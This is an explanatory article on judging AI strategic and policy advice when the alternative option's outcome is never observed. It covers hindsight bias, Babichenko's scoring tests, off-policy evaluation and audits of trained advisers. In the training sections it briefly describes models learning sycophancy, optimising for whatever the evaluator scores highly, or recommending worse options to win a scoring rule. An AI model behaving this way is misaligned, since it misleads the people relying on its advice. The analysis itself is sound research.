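# Evaluating AI advice on strategy and policy when the rejected option is never tried

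## Why the rejected option leaves advice hard to judge

People and institutions now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini whether to enter a market, impose a tariff, move troops or leave a job. Such advice is hard to evaluate because whoever takes one option never sees what the others would have led to. Economists, historians and military planners have long faced this problem with human advisers, and each field has developed partial substitutes for the missing evidence. AI adds a complication because developers also train their models on the scores that evaluators give.

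A government whose neighbour is testing missiles can impose sanctions or open talks. Officials consult an AI system, which recommends sanctions, and the cabinet agrees. Two years later the tests stop. The government then knows the date of the last test, what exporters lost and which allies joined in, but nobody can observe what would have happened if it had opened talks instead. The tests might have stopped within six months, or continued in secret after a signed agreement. Archives may one day show what the neighbour's leaders told one another, which could make one of these outcomes seem more likely, but they can't establish how the talks would have gone.

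The *options* are sanctions and talks. The *adviser* is the AI system, which recommends one. The *decision-maker* is the cabinet, which chooses one, whether or not it follows the advice. The *evaluator* is whoever later scores the advice, which could be a panel of retired diplomats, the voters, the minister who asked for it, or a second AI model. The *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened if the cabinet had chosen talks.

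### Two outcomes, one observation

Statisticians write this down in the notation of potential outcomes. Let *a* stand for sanctions and *b* for talks, and let *Y* measure how things turn out on some agreed scale, higher being better. (Agreeing on the scale is hard enough. How many lost export jobs is a missile test worth?) The case has two values from the start, *Y(a)* and *Y(b)*, and the value of the advice to choose *a* over *b* is their difference:

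*Y(a) − Y(b)*

The cabinet chose *a*, so the record contains only *Y(a)*, and nobody can calculate the difference between that outcome and the rejected option's. Better record-keeping would not help, because the second outcome never occurred.

Hindsight scoring grades advice by the result of the chosen option, but it also relies on a guess about *Y(b)*, the result of the rejected one. The guess is usually that things would have stayed as they were, so if the tests stopped, the advice is judged good. A decision-maker can guess just as easily when the result is bad. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, points out that one can always claim the alternative would have been worse, and no observation will confirm or refute the claim. His leading example is a government and its opposition. The public sees what follows from the government's choices but not what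 would have followed from the opposition's proposals.

A second difference is easy to mistake for the first. Write *D(1)* for the option the cabinet picks after hearing the adviser and *D(0)* for the one it would have picked without. What the consultation itself achieved is then

*Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))*

If the cabinet was going to impose sanctions anyway, this is zero, however good the advice.

When decisions determine which outcomes are recorded across a set of cases, statisticians call it the *selective labels problem*. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrestee on a signature or require cash bail. If the judge requires cash, nobody sees how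 that person would have behaved on a signature alone.

The researchers got around this problem by randomising the advice, giving the judge a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of hearings. Because the hearings were split at random, the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature alone should be the same in both groups. The judge released some of these people, and the researchers can count them. The rest were needlessly required to post bail, and no one can identify them. But since the two shares add up to the same total in each group, if the group with recommendations has two percentage points fewer people rightly released, it must have two points more who were needlessly required to post bail. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in error between judging with the algorithm and judging without it, even though they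 can't know either error rate.

In the interim data, the judge misclassified as many arrestees with the recommendations as without them. If the algorithm or a large language model had decided alone, the classifications would have been worse.

### Luck, skill and persuasion

Talk about advice tends to run four things together: a good result, a good decision, a good recommendation and a persuasive one.

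The missile tests stopped, so the cabinet got a good result, but whether it made a good decision depends on what it knew when it chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on the evidence available beforehand, sanctions had a 70% chance of stopping the tests and talks had a 40% chance. Suppose also that 100 governments in that position impose sanctions and another 100 open talks.

| | Tests stop | Tests go on |
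|---|---|---|
| Sanctions (the better choice on the evidence) | 70 governments: sound choice, good result | 30 governments: sound choice, bad luck |
| Talks (the worse choice on the evidence) | 40 governments: poor choice, good luck | 60 governments: poor choice, bad result |

Hindsight scoring fails the 30 governments that chose well but were unlucky and passes the 40 that chose poorly but were lucky. A single result is still some evidence. An evaluator who thinks it 50% likely that a government chose well, and then sees the tests stop, should raise that to about 64% (0.7 divided by 1.1). Over twenty similar cases, the sound choice would succeed 14 times on average and the poor one 8, so luck would mostly average out, but few governments face that many similar missile crises.

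An evaluator has to judge the recommendation by the information the AI system had, which was the file. The cabinet may also have had an intercepted cable showing that the neighbour's president was about to fall. In that case, the AI system could have been right to recommend sanctions based on the file, even though imposing them would be a mistake. If the cabinet overruled the advice, it would deserve credit, but the AI system would not deserve blame.

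An adviser is persuasive if its advice changes the decision, making *D(1)* differ from *D(0)*, regardless of any effect on the outcome *Y*. The Wisconsin judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no accompanying gain in accuracy.

Language models may be especially apt to give advice that sounds better reasoned than it is, because they write so fluently about the particulars of a case. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona that put workplace dilemmas to seven models in some 15,000 simulations. Each dilemma was a choice between two strategies, such as long-term and short-term growth. The models usually favored the same strategy whatever the company's circumstances, and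 rewording the prompt often did not change their choice. This does not prove the advice wrong, because nobody tried both strategies, and the fashionable answer may often be right. But the tailored wording is poor evidence that the model has weighed the case. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, sees no reason to believe that the sources a chatbot lists produced its output, and recommends checking whether they support it.

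### Why strategy is harder than bail

The Wisconsin design works because bail hearings are numerous and resemble one another. The researchers treat the hearings as independent draws from one population and assume that advice in one hearing does not affect the next. They included only first arrests to make the second assumption more believable. Similarly, a lender sees thousands of applicants and learns fairly soon who has missed a payment.

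A foreign ministry might weigh sanctions against a nuclear-armed neighbour once in a decade. The result takes years to arrive, so even a clear verdict on the advice would probably concern an AI model that is no longer in use. Babichenko considers comparing the country with others that chose differently, or with its own past, but calls both comparisons debatable because it is often unclear which country or period is comparable. A company weighing a merger has much the same trouble finding a comparable company.

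Other players also respond to decisions on strategy and policy. A government under sanctions finds new buyers for its oil, a rival that expects sanctions may build up reserves first, and a third country that watches the episode will draw its own conclusions about the next one. Each decision changes the conditions for those that follow. The bail analysis has to rule out such effects. This is more reasonable for bail because arrestees do little, if anything, to study a judge's habits and rearrange their lives to exploit them.

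Asking for advice can itself change the outcome. The trial in Wisconsin required that arrestees not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation, so that the advice could affect them only through the judge's decision. Such concealment is seldom possible in politics. When critics said that inviting two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine their independence, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, replied on X that he had checked with Google's AI. The post set off an outcry, as The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* recounts. The consultation therefore had effects separate from those of the invitation.

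### Trusting a model and training one

When a human consultant gives the advice, not knowing how the rejected option would have turned out mainly makes it hard for the client to decide whether to trust and rehire that person. The problem is larger with an AI system because thousands of decision-makers may consult the same model, and a bias in it will affect all their decisions at once.

The gap also matters when developers train the model. In one common method, people, or another model standing in for them, grade or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model has no access to *Y(a) − Y(b)* in this process, so it learns to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly.

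If the evaluator scores advice by results, training on the cases in the table above would reinforce 40 poor recommendations and punish 30 sound ones. With enough cases, that noise would average out and the model would still come to favour sanctions. More cases would not remove bias, however. For example, if the developer collects results after six months, a model can raise its score by recommending whatever looks good at six months. If the evaluator scores the advice before any result exists, it can reward only the text. The model may then learn to write what that evaluator finds convincing, including through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts support. Babichenko proves a related result for rivals who care only about passing the evaluator's test, showing that the test itself can lead to decisions far from the best ones.

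### How far decision-makers already use such advice

Executives use AI for strategy fairly widely and, by their own account, cautiously. In a survey of 500 senior executives in August and September 2025, reported in Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), 17% actively used AI to support strategic decisions such as acquisitions or market entry, and another 42% did so selectively. These two figures probably overstate the use of advice from language models, because Capgemini sells AI consulting and its definition of AI includes ordinary forecasting dashboards. Only 1% of the executives said they tend to follow the AI when it contradicts their own judgement. If executives almost never follow advice they disagree with, evaluators will have few chances to see how such advice turns out.

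The same publication mentions Ada, a non-voting AI member of the investment committee at the American firm General Atlantic. Ada agrees with its human colleagues 80–90% of the time, but that figure doesn't show who is right when they disagree, which is when a second opinion would be useful.

Politicians vary in how much they use chatbots for their work. Lee said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and analysis, according to The Business Times. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that neither Britain's technology secretary nor its AI minister had used a chatbot for ministerial business since their appointment in September 2025. The previous technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice.

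The US armed forces have gone further and use AI decision-support systems at combatant command headquarters around the globe, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (DefenseScoop, 2026), General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, says AI lets his staff give other commanders options sooner. Most of his examples concern logistics. Officials say commanders still make the decisions. The available figures are about speed and manpower. For example, CSET cites an Army corps that needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Anyone can measure such gains without knowing how a rejected option would have turned out, but they don't show whether the commander chose the better option.

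### What can stand in for the missing outcome

An evaluator who wants an answer anyway has to measure something else in place of the counterfactual outcome. Any such measurement is a *proxy test*, and each rests on an assumption that may fail:

- Track records: the results of the options that decision-makers took reveal something about the quality of advice they turned down.
- Records of past decisions: every option was sometimes chosen in every kind of case, and the records contain whatever drove the choice.
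- Randomised trials: there are many comparable decision-makers, their results arrive before the trial ends, and advice to one does not affect another.
- Wargames: players choose as real leaders would, and the umpires get the consequences roughly right.
- Simulated economies and populations: simulated people respond to an untried policy as real people would.
- Audits of official forecasts: the later estimate of a policy's effect has the right baseline, which is itself a counterfactual.
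- Historical cases: the model does not already know how the case ended.
- Expert review: sound reasoning on paper goes with better outcomes, and separate reviewers can agree on what is sound.
- Organised dissent: the critics find the flaws that matter, and the decision-maker is still willing to change course.

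## What a track record shows about an adviser whose advice was not followed

The simplest proxy test is to count how many of an adviser's past recommendations turned out well. When the decision-maker followed the advice, the known result at least came from the option the adviser recommended. When the decision-maker rejected it, evaluators usually use the result of the other option instead, which is a form of hindsight scoring. If a cabinet opens talks against its AI system's advice and the talks fail, people say the system was right, and if the talks succeed, they say it was wrong.

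Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's own choices succeed 80% of the time and that the options its AI adviser preferred would have succeeded 90% of the time. Hindsight scoring counts the adviser as wrong whenever the company's choice succeeds, which is 80 cases out of 100, even though the company would have done better by following its advice. In a business where most ventures fail, an adviser who objects to everything scores very well. The score mostly measures how often the decision-maker succeeds, and a longer record only makes that measurement more precise.

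### How many decisions a fair count needs

Even an evaluator who knew the right answer to every past decision would need a long record to distinguish an adviser who picks the better of two options 55% of the time from one who flips a coin. Over *n* decisions, the coin's share of right answers averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. To let a coin pass only 5% of the time, the evaluator must set the pass mark 1.645 standard deviations above that average, at 0.5 + 0.822/√*n*.

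The adviser's share averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.497/√*n*. For the adviser to pass 80% of the time, the pass mark must lie 0.842 of these standard deviations below 0.55. Both conditions hold when

0.5 + 0.822/√*n* = 0.55 − 0.419/√*n*

This gives √*n* = 1.241/0.05 = 24.8, so *n* is about 616. A board that takes four large decisions a year would need 154 years.

Over 20 decisions, the adviser would need to get at least 15 right to pass the same 5% test. Coin flips would pass about 2% of the time and an adviser who is right 55% of the time would pass about 6% of the time, so the test would almost always miss a real but modest edge. A large edge takes fewer decisions to detect, only about 37 for an adviser who is right 70% of the time.

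An evaluator can compare an adviser with the decision-maker only on the cases where the two disagree. If Ada, the AI member of General Atlantic's investment committee, disagrees with its colleagues about 15% of the time, the committee would have to make more than 4,000 decisions to produce 616 disagreements.

An AI model that advises thousands of clients could reach such numbers within days, but the calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If 600 exporters ask the same model about the same tariff, they'll probably get much the same answer. It will be right or wrong for nearly all of them together, so statistically their decisions are closer to one observation than to 600.

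### Knowing the ending changes the judgement

Since nobody can look up the right answers, evaluators judge whether the advice was sensible at the time, usually already knowing what happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, examines how this knowledge affects judgment. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar episodes, such as Britain's campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. He didn't tell some students which ending had happened, and told others that a particular one had, which was usually untrue. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

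Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made, reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students told of a British victory also gave more weight to the line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses.

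Learning an outcome can legitimately raise someone's estimate of how likely it was, because the outcome is itself evidence. Fischhoff therefore told other students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. When he asked a further group to guess what uninformed students had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. That task resembles an evaluator's job when reviewing somebody else's decision.

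Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on it, on subjects including labour disputes, medical diagnoses and terrorist attacks. Direct repetitions have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found a clear effect. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, since researchers have found it so widely, but Fischhoff's ten points are a poor guide to its size elsewhere. Expertise may reduce it. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Gerth, 2025), which Gerth calls exploratory, found the bias in novices who rated offenders' risk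 of reoffending but not in experts.

People also think better of a decision because it worked, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) studied this with medical decisions and monetary gambles. One of its experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found higher ratings for the same decision after a success.

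Having a language model score the advice may not remove hindsight bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that language models behaved in line with human cognitive biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of judgement situations, although that range covers cognitive biases in general and is weak evidence about hindsight bias in particular. An evaluator can avoid some of the bias by grading the advice before the result is known. AI advice suits this approach because the transcript preserves exactly what the adviser recommended and on what information. Human memory is less reliable. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people for predictions before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When people later believed that an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

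### A score that identifies the better-informed party

Even an unbiased evaluator with a very long record would not know the result of the rejected option. Babichenko asks whether a cleverer scoring rule could overcome this. In his model, a decision-maker and an adviser face a long series of choices, each with *n* options. For each choice, both name an option at the same time. The decision-maker's option goes ahead, and everyone sees its result, *u*, a number of at least 1. Nobody sees what the adviser's option would have produced unless both named the same one.

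One of the two parties knows everything the other knows and something more, and the extra knowledge would let it choose better on average. The evaluator has to work out which party this is. Each party wants only to be judged the better informed, and neither cares about the results for their own sake.

Babichenko concentrates on *scoring tests*, in which the evaluator gives each period a number based on the two named options and the observed result, then takes the average. His rule is:

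- if both name the same option, the score is +*u*;
- if they name different options, the score is −*u*/(*n* − 1).

The decision-maker wins if the average is positive or zero, and the adviser wins if it is negative. So the decision-maker tries to match the adviser, who tries not to be matched. Dividing by *n* − 1 compensates the decision-maker because matching is harder with more options.

Suppose there are two options, worth 9 and 1, and both parties know it. The scores are then:

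| | Adviser names the 9 | Adviser names the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker takes the 9 | +9 | −9 |
| Decision-maker takes the 1 | −1 | +1 |

A decision-maker who always took the 9 would lose, because the adviser would always name the 1. The decision-maker can avoid this by choosing at random with the right probabilities. If the decision-maker takes the 9 with probability *q*, the average score is 10*q* − 1 when the adviser names the 9 and 1 − 10*q* when it names the 1. Only *q* = 0.1 avoids an average loss in both cases. The decision-maker therefore takes the better option one time in ten under the test, and the average result is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, instead of 9.

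The test identifies the better-informed party because these proportions depend on what the options are worth. Suppose option A is worth 9 and B is worth 1 in half the periods, the values are swapped in the other half, and only the adviser knows which is which. The decision-maker ought to take A 10% of the time when it is worth 9 and 90% of the time when it is worth 1, but can't tell the two cases apart and might as well split evenly. The adviser then names the worse option every time. Half the time the decision-maker takes the better option, so they differ and the score is −9. The other half, they agree on the worse option and the score is +1. The average is −4, and the decision-maker can't improve it with any other fixed proportion. If only the decision-maker knows the values, it can use the right proportions each time, hold the average at zero and win the tie.

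In this example, the adviser shows that it knows more by recommending the worse option. A developer who used the rule as a training reward could end up with a knowledgeable model that gives bad advice.

### What the test costs

Babichenko proves that no other scoring test avoids this loss. With two options, a scoring test that always identifies the better-informed party can't guarantee more than half of what the decision-maker could achieve by choosing well, and tossing a coin between the options already achieves half.

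The proof uses a safe option worth, say, 100 and a risky one that pays either 1 or a million. If the million is impossible, the decision-maker should take the 100. If the million has a 1% chance, the risky option is worth about 10,000 on average, so the decision-maker should take it. But any scoring test that identifies the better-informed party makes the decision-maker randomise, and the probability of taking the risky option can be only slightly lower when the million is impossible than when it has a 1% chance. A decision-maker who takes the risky option more than half the time when it is worthwhile will therefore also take it about half the time when it can only pay 1. The theorem concerns such worst cases, and a test may do less harm in milder ones.

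More elaborate tests can do better. For example, the evaluator could apply the scoring rule only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in all the others. Over a long enough run, this identifies the better party almost every time, with almost no loss. But it uses only 100 of the first 10,000 periods for the comparison, so it is of little use to a foreign ministry.

### When one party has already seen the other's choice

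People normally consult an AI adviser before deciding. Under the rule above, a decision-maker who has heard the advice can get a positive score in every period and win by always following it, however ignorant they are. If the decision-maker commits first, as governments usually do before the opposition responds, the adviser can win just as easily by always disagreeing.

Babichenko proves that when one party moves before the other, no scoring test can in general identify the better-informed party, whichever goes first. When both move at once, the less-informed party can be identified because it can't find the right proportions in which to mix its choices. A party that moves second doesn't have to guess what the other will do, so the score itself would have to show whether the first mover's option was better. That depends on the results of both options, and the evaluator has only one.

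There is an exception when one option is safe, with a known value, and the adviser speaks first. A company that receives offers to buy other firms is roughly in this position, because it knows the value of declining, *c*. If the company declines, the period scores zero. If it buys, and the purchase turns out to be worth *u*, the score is *u* − *c* when the adviser said to decline and *c* − *u* when the adviser said to buy, so the adviser's mistakes count in the company's favour. An average of zero counts in the adviser's favour.

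If the adviser is better informed than the company, it can give its honest opinion, and no choice of purchases by the company will make that opinion look wrong on average. If the company is better informed, it can make the adviser look wrong, but at some expense. It would have to buy whenever it knows the advice is wrong, even if the adviser has recommended a bad purchase, and decline whenever the advice is right, even if the adviser has spotted a bargain.

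The exception doesn't apply if the company has to commit first. The adviser may be right that an acquisition target the company turned down was a bargain, but it can't prove this because nobody sees how the purchase would have gone.

### When both simply choose what they think best

Babichenko shows that honesty makes identification impossible. In his example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays 1 or 3. Both parties favour the risky option whenever they think a 3 is more likely than not. He compares a situation in which the adviser knows more with one in which the decision-maker does.

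| Share of periods | Decision-maker takes | Adviser recommends | Observed result | Chance of a 3 from the risky option if the adviser knows more | Chance of a 3 if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | safe | safe | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| One third | safe | risky | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| One third | risky | risky | 3 in four periods out of five | 80% | 80% |

The evaluator sees only the first four columns, which are identical in both situations. In the periods of disagreement, following the adviser would have brought 2.6 on average in one situation and 1.8 in the other, compared with 2 for playing safe. The evaluator can't tell from the record, however long it is, which situation they are in.

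### How well an AI adviser fits the model

This last example is the relevant one for most present uses of AI advice. A company that asks a chatbot about a merger is not usually competing with it for an evaluator's approval, and a chatbot that no developer has trained on this kind of test has little reason to tailor its advice to it. Babichenko's positive result requires both parties to care only about winning. Training a model on the verdict would bring the adviser closer to that, but the decision-maker would also have to care only about winning, and the earlier example suggests what would happen to the advice.

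The timing is easier to arrange. A board could seal its decision before opening the adviser's recommendation, so that neither choice influences the other. This would make the test cleaner, but the board could not use the advice in making that decision.

The assumption that one party knows everything the other knows seldom holds for AI advisers. A cabinet may have an intercepted cable that its AI system has never seen, while the system may know far more about how sanctions worked in other countries. There may therefore be no single better-informed party, and which one knows more could differ between missile tests and fishing rights.

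The model also assumes that exporters, generals and everyone else value results in the same way. Babichenko notes that when groups want different things, there is no single best decision to judge anyone against.

An AI adviser comes closest to meeting the requirement for many periods. Babichenko's test still works if each period brings a different choice, but the better-informed party must keep at least some minimum advantage in every period, and the number of periods needed grows quickly as that advantage shrinks. His guarantee for a finite record begins at 16/*δ*⁴ periods, where *δ* is the average scoring margin per period by which a better-informed adviser can be sure of winning. If *δ* is 0.5, that is 256 periods, and if it is 0.1, it is 160,000. The model also assumes that results arrive immediately, and Babichenko expects delays to make the evaluator's task harder.

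### Asking for forecasts as well as recommendations

Economists have had more success with testing people who state probabilities. A single forecaster is still hard to test, because someone who knows nothing can forecast strategically and pass many tests designed for someone who knows the true probabilities. Babichenko cites Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) among the works that avoid this problem by slightly weakening the test's demands. Comparing two forecasters is easier. He cites Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) among the works showing that an evaluator can identify the better-informed one, and says that such tests typically encourage both to report their most accurate forecasts. Forecasts are easier to test than recommendations because the event occurs or fails to occur whatever the forecasters said, so the evaluator can check both forecasts.

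Babichenko proposes judging advisers by their forecasts. The adviser states in advance what result it expects from each option, the decision-maker does the same for the option it picks, and the evaluator compares both forecasts with what happened. If the score is the squared error, each party does best on average by stating its expectation honestly, and in his model the better-informed one wins in the long run. An AI system can easily supply such forecasts. For example, it could tell a cabinet before the decision that sanctions have a 70% chance of stopping missile tests within two years and talks have a 40% chance. If the cabinet imposes sanctions, the evaluator can score the 70% forecast.

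The 40% remains unchecked, though, and the recommendation depended on the gap between the two forecasts. An adviser who understands sanctions well but misjudges talks would score well for as long as the cabinet kept choosing sanctions. Forecast scores are therefore better evidence of how well an adviser understands the chosen options than of whether people should have chosen differently.

Babichenko's other remedy is to let both parties take turns deciding and compare the results. Voters do something like this when they change governments. A company could follow its AI adviser's choice in some cases and its managers' choice in others. If every option is sometimes tried in every kind of case, statisticians can use the records to estimate what the rejected options would have led to.

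## Estimating the rejected option from records of past decisions

If a firm decides against expanding, the accounts of similar firms that did expand give some evidence of how expanding might have turned out. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how a new decision rule would have done, even though the recorded decisions followed a different one. For an AI adviser, the new rule is "do whatever the adviser recommends".

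### Correcting for who chose what

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator has the accounts of 200 firms, half of them financially strong and half weak.

| | Expanded | Held |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strong firms | 80 firms, average profit 10 | 20 firms, average profit 6 |
| 100 weak firms | 20 firms, average profit −4 | 80 firms, average profit 2 |

The firms that expanded made 7.2 on average and those that held made 2.8. We can't conclude from this that expansion is good advice for everyone, because 80 of the 100 firms that expanded were strong, and strong firms do better whichever option they take.

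The evaluator can correct for this with the *propensity*, the probability that a given kind of firm chose a given option. The propensity to expand was 0.8 for strong firms and 0.2 for weak ones. The evaluator divides each firm's profit by the propensity of the option it took. Each of the 20 weak firms that expanded then counts five times, so together they represent all 100 weak firms.

Let *xᵢ* be the kind of firm, *aᵢ* the option it took, *yᵢ* its profit and *p* the propensity. The new rule, *π*, would choose *π(xᵢ)* for that firm. The *inverse-propensity* estimate of the rule's value is

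*V(π)* = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*aᵢ* = *π(xᵢ)*] · *yᵢ* / *p(aᵢ | xᵢ)*

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the firm did what the new rule would have chosen and 0 if it didn't, so only the matching firms count. For the 200 firms, this gives:

- Always expand: (80 × 10/0.8 − 20 × 4/0.2)/200 = (1,000 − 400)/200 = 3
- Always hold: (20 × 6/0.2 + 80 × 2/0.8)/200 = (600 + 200)/200 = 4
- Expand only if strong: (80 × 10/0.8 + 80 × 2/0.8)/200 = (1,000 + 200)/200 = 6

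Advising every firm to hold is therefore better than advising every firm to expand, which reverses the result of the raw comparison. Basing the advice on each firm's strength is better still.

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces this estimator to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The estimator is reliable only if the records contain enough firms of each kind that took each option. If just one weak firm had expanded, its propensity would be 0.01 and its profit would count 100 times. The estimate for "always expand" would be 3 if that firm lost 4, but 11 if it happened to make 12.

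### When nobody in the records tried the option

Now suppose all 100 weak firms held and made 2. The records then lack *overlap*, the condition that every option under comparison was sometimes chosen in every kind of case. The evaluator can still value "always hold" at 4 and "expand only if strong" at 6, because weak firms hold under both rules.

The value of "always expand" is now 5 + *w*/2, where *w* is the average profit weak firms would have made by expanding. If the evaluator knows only that profits in this industry lie between −10 and 10, the value could be anywhere from 0 to 10. These limits are called *bounds*, and more records of the same kind won't narrow them. The inverse-propensity formula still returns a single number, 5, which amounts to assuming that weak firms would have broken even on average.

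A statistical model can predict how the rejected option would have turned out, but the prediction may depend almost entirely on the model's form. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, fit a straight line and a curve to the same simulated data. The two nearly match where there are data but diverge enormously outside that range. King and Zeng also reanalysed a well-known study of UN peacebuilding after civil wars. They found that its central conclusion depended on counterfactuals too far from any recorded case, and that changing the model's specification changed the estimated effect of UN intervention. They conclude that history holds too little information to answer some questions.

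### Combining weights with predictions

Predictions are still useful when an evaluator can check them against some real cases. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start with a predicted result for each case, *m(x, a)*, and then correct it with the weighted prediction errors:

*V(π)* = (1/*n*) Σ { *m(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))* + **1**[*aᵢ* = *π(xᵢ)*] · (*yᵢ* − *m(xᵢ, aᵢ)*) / *p(aᵢ | xᵢ)* }

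Suppose that, for the original 200 firms, the evaluator rightly predicts that strong firms make 10 by expanding but wrongly predicts that weak ones break even. Using only these predictions, the evaluator would value "always expand" at 5. The 20 weak firms that expanded each made 4 less than predicted. Each counts five times, so correcting for the shortfall lowers the estimate by 2, to the correct value of 3.

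If the predictions are right and the propensities wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero and the estimate is again 3. The method is called *doubly robust* because only one of the two needs to be right. If the predictions are wrong and the evaluator also puts the weak firms' propensity to expand at 0.4, the estimate is 4. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the two errors, so it is small when either error is small.

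The researchers tested the doubly robust method on nine data sets in which they knew the result of every option, hiding all but one result per case. Estimates from predictions alone were much more biased than the inverse-propensity and doubly robust estimates, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the inverse-propensity ones. But the researchers knew the exact propensities because they had chosen at random which result to reveal, whereas nobody knows the propensities for a board's decision to expand.

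### What randomising the recommendation identifies

Nobody knows a judge's propensity to require cash bail either, since the judge may react to something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. Ben-Michael and colleagues didn't need it for their Wisconsin trial, because they randomly chose whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, with even odds in each of the 1,891 first-arrest cases. This let them compare the judge's errors with and without the recommendations, and they found no significant difference.

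The researchers couldn't measure as directly how the algorithm would have done on its own, because it never decided a case. The records show how people behaved if the judge released them when the algorithm recommended cash bail. But if the judge required cash from someone the algorithm would have released, there is no record of how that person would have behaved under the algorithm's decision. Suppose this happens with five people in every 100. On those five, the algorithm might have made anywhere from five fewer errors than the judge to five more, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on its performance.

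The bounds were still informative, partly because the algorithm tended to be harsher than the judge, so many of their disagreements were about people the judge had released. The algorithm would have required cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers gave the same inputs. Neither differed clearly from the judge in how often it would have released someone who went on to commit a new crime.

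Whether the judge was better overall therefore depends on how bad each error is. The results favour the judge over the algorithm if requiring cash needlessly is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. At lower ratios the bounds don't show which was better, but the results didn't favour the algorithm at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers also classed decisions as correct based only on what would have happened after release. If someone would have committed a crime even after posting bail, requiring bail counts as correct although it wouldn't have prevented the crime.

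### Auditing an adviser trained on a model's scores

Unlike the Wisconsin algorithm, which chooses between two recommendations, a chatbot can recommend almost anything. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight language model Qwen3.5-27B to advise businesses on increasing gross profit. The researchers, who work at the accounting software company Intuit, sorted the advice into a fixed list of business actions so they could compare it with past decisions.

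For each business, the model wrote 12 recommendations. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded them against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The criteria included citing a figure from the accounts, naming a specific supplier or expense, and quantifying the expected gain. Advice that would seriously harm the business scored zero. Training then reinforced the recommendations that scored above the average of the 12.

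Since a model can learn to please the judge without giving better advice, the researchers also audited the recommendations against logged business results:

1. A separate language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 actions, and the researchers excluded recommendations that matched none.
2. For the 49 actions with enough records, they made doubly robust estimates of the action's effect on annual gross-profit growth. They averaged these within ten bands of businesses, grouped by their propensity to take the action.
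3. Each new recommendation received the average effect for its action and band.

| Adviser | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated gain in profit growth | Recommendations with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
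| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |

The trained adviser's estimated gain was about twice that of the best commercial model, but the adviser had more than half of that lead before training. The judge ranked the untrained model last, but it came second in the audit, so well-written advice is clearly not the same as advice that points to profitable actions. Opus 4.5 did worst in the audit, but training on its scores raised the adviser's estimated gain by a third.

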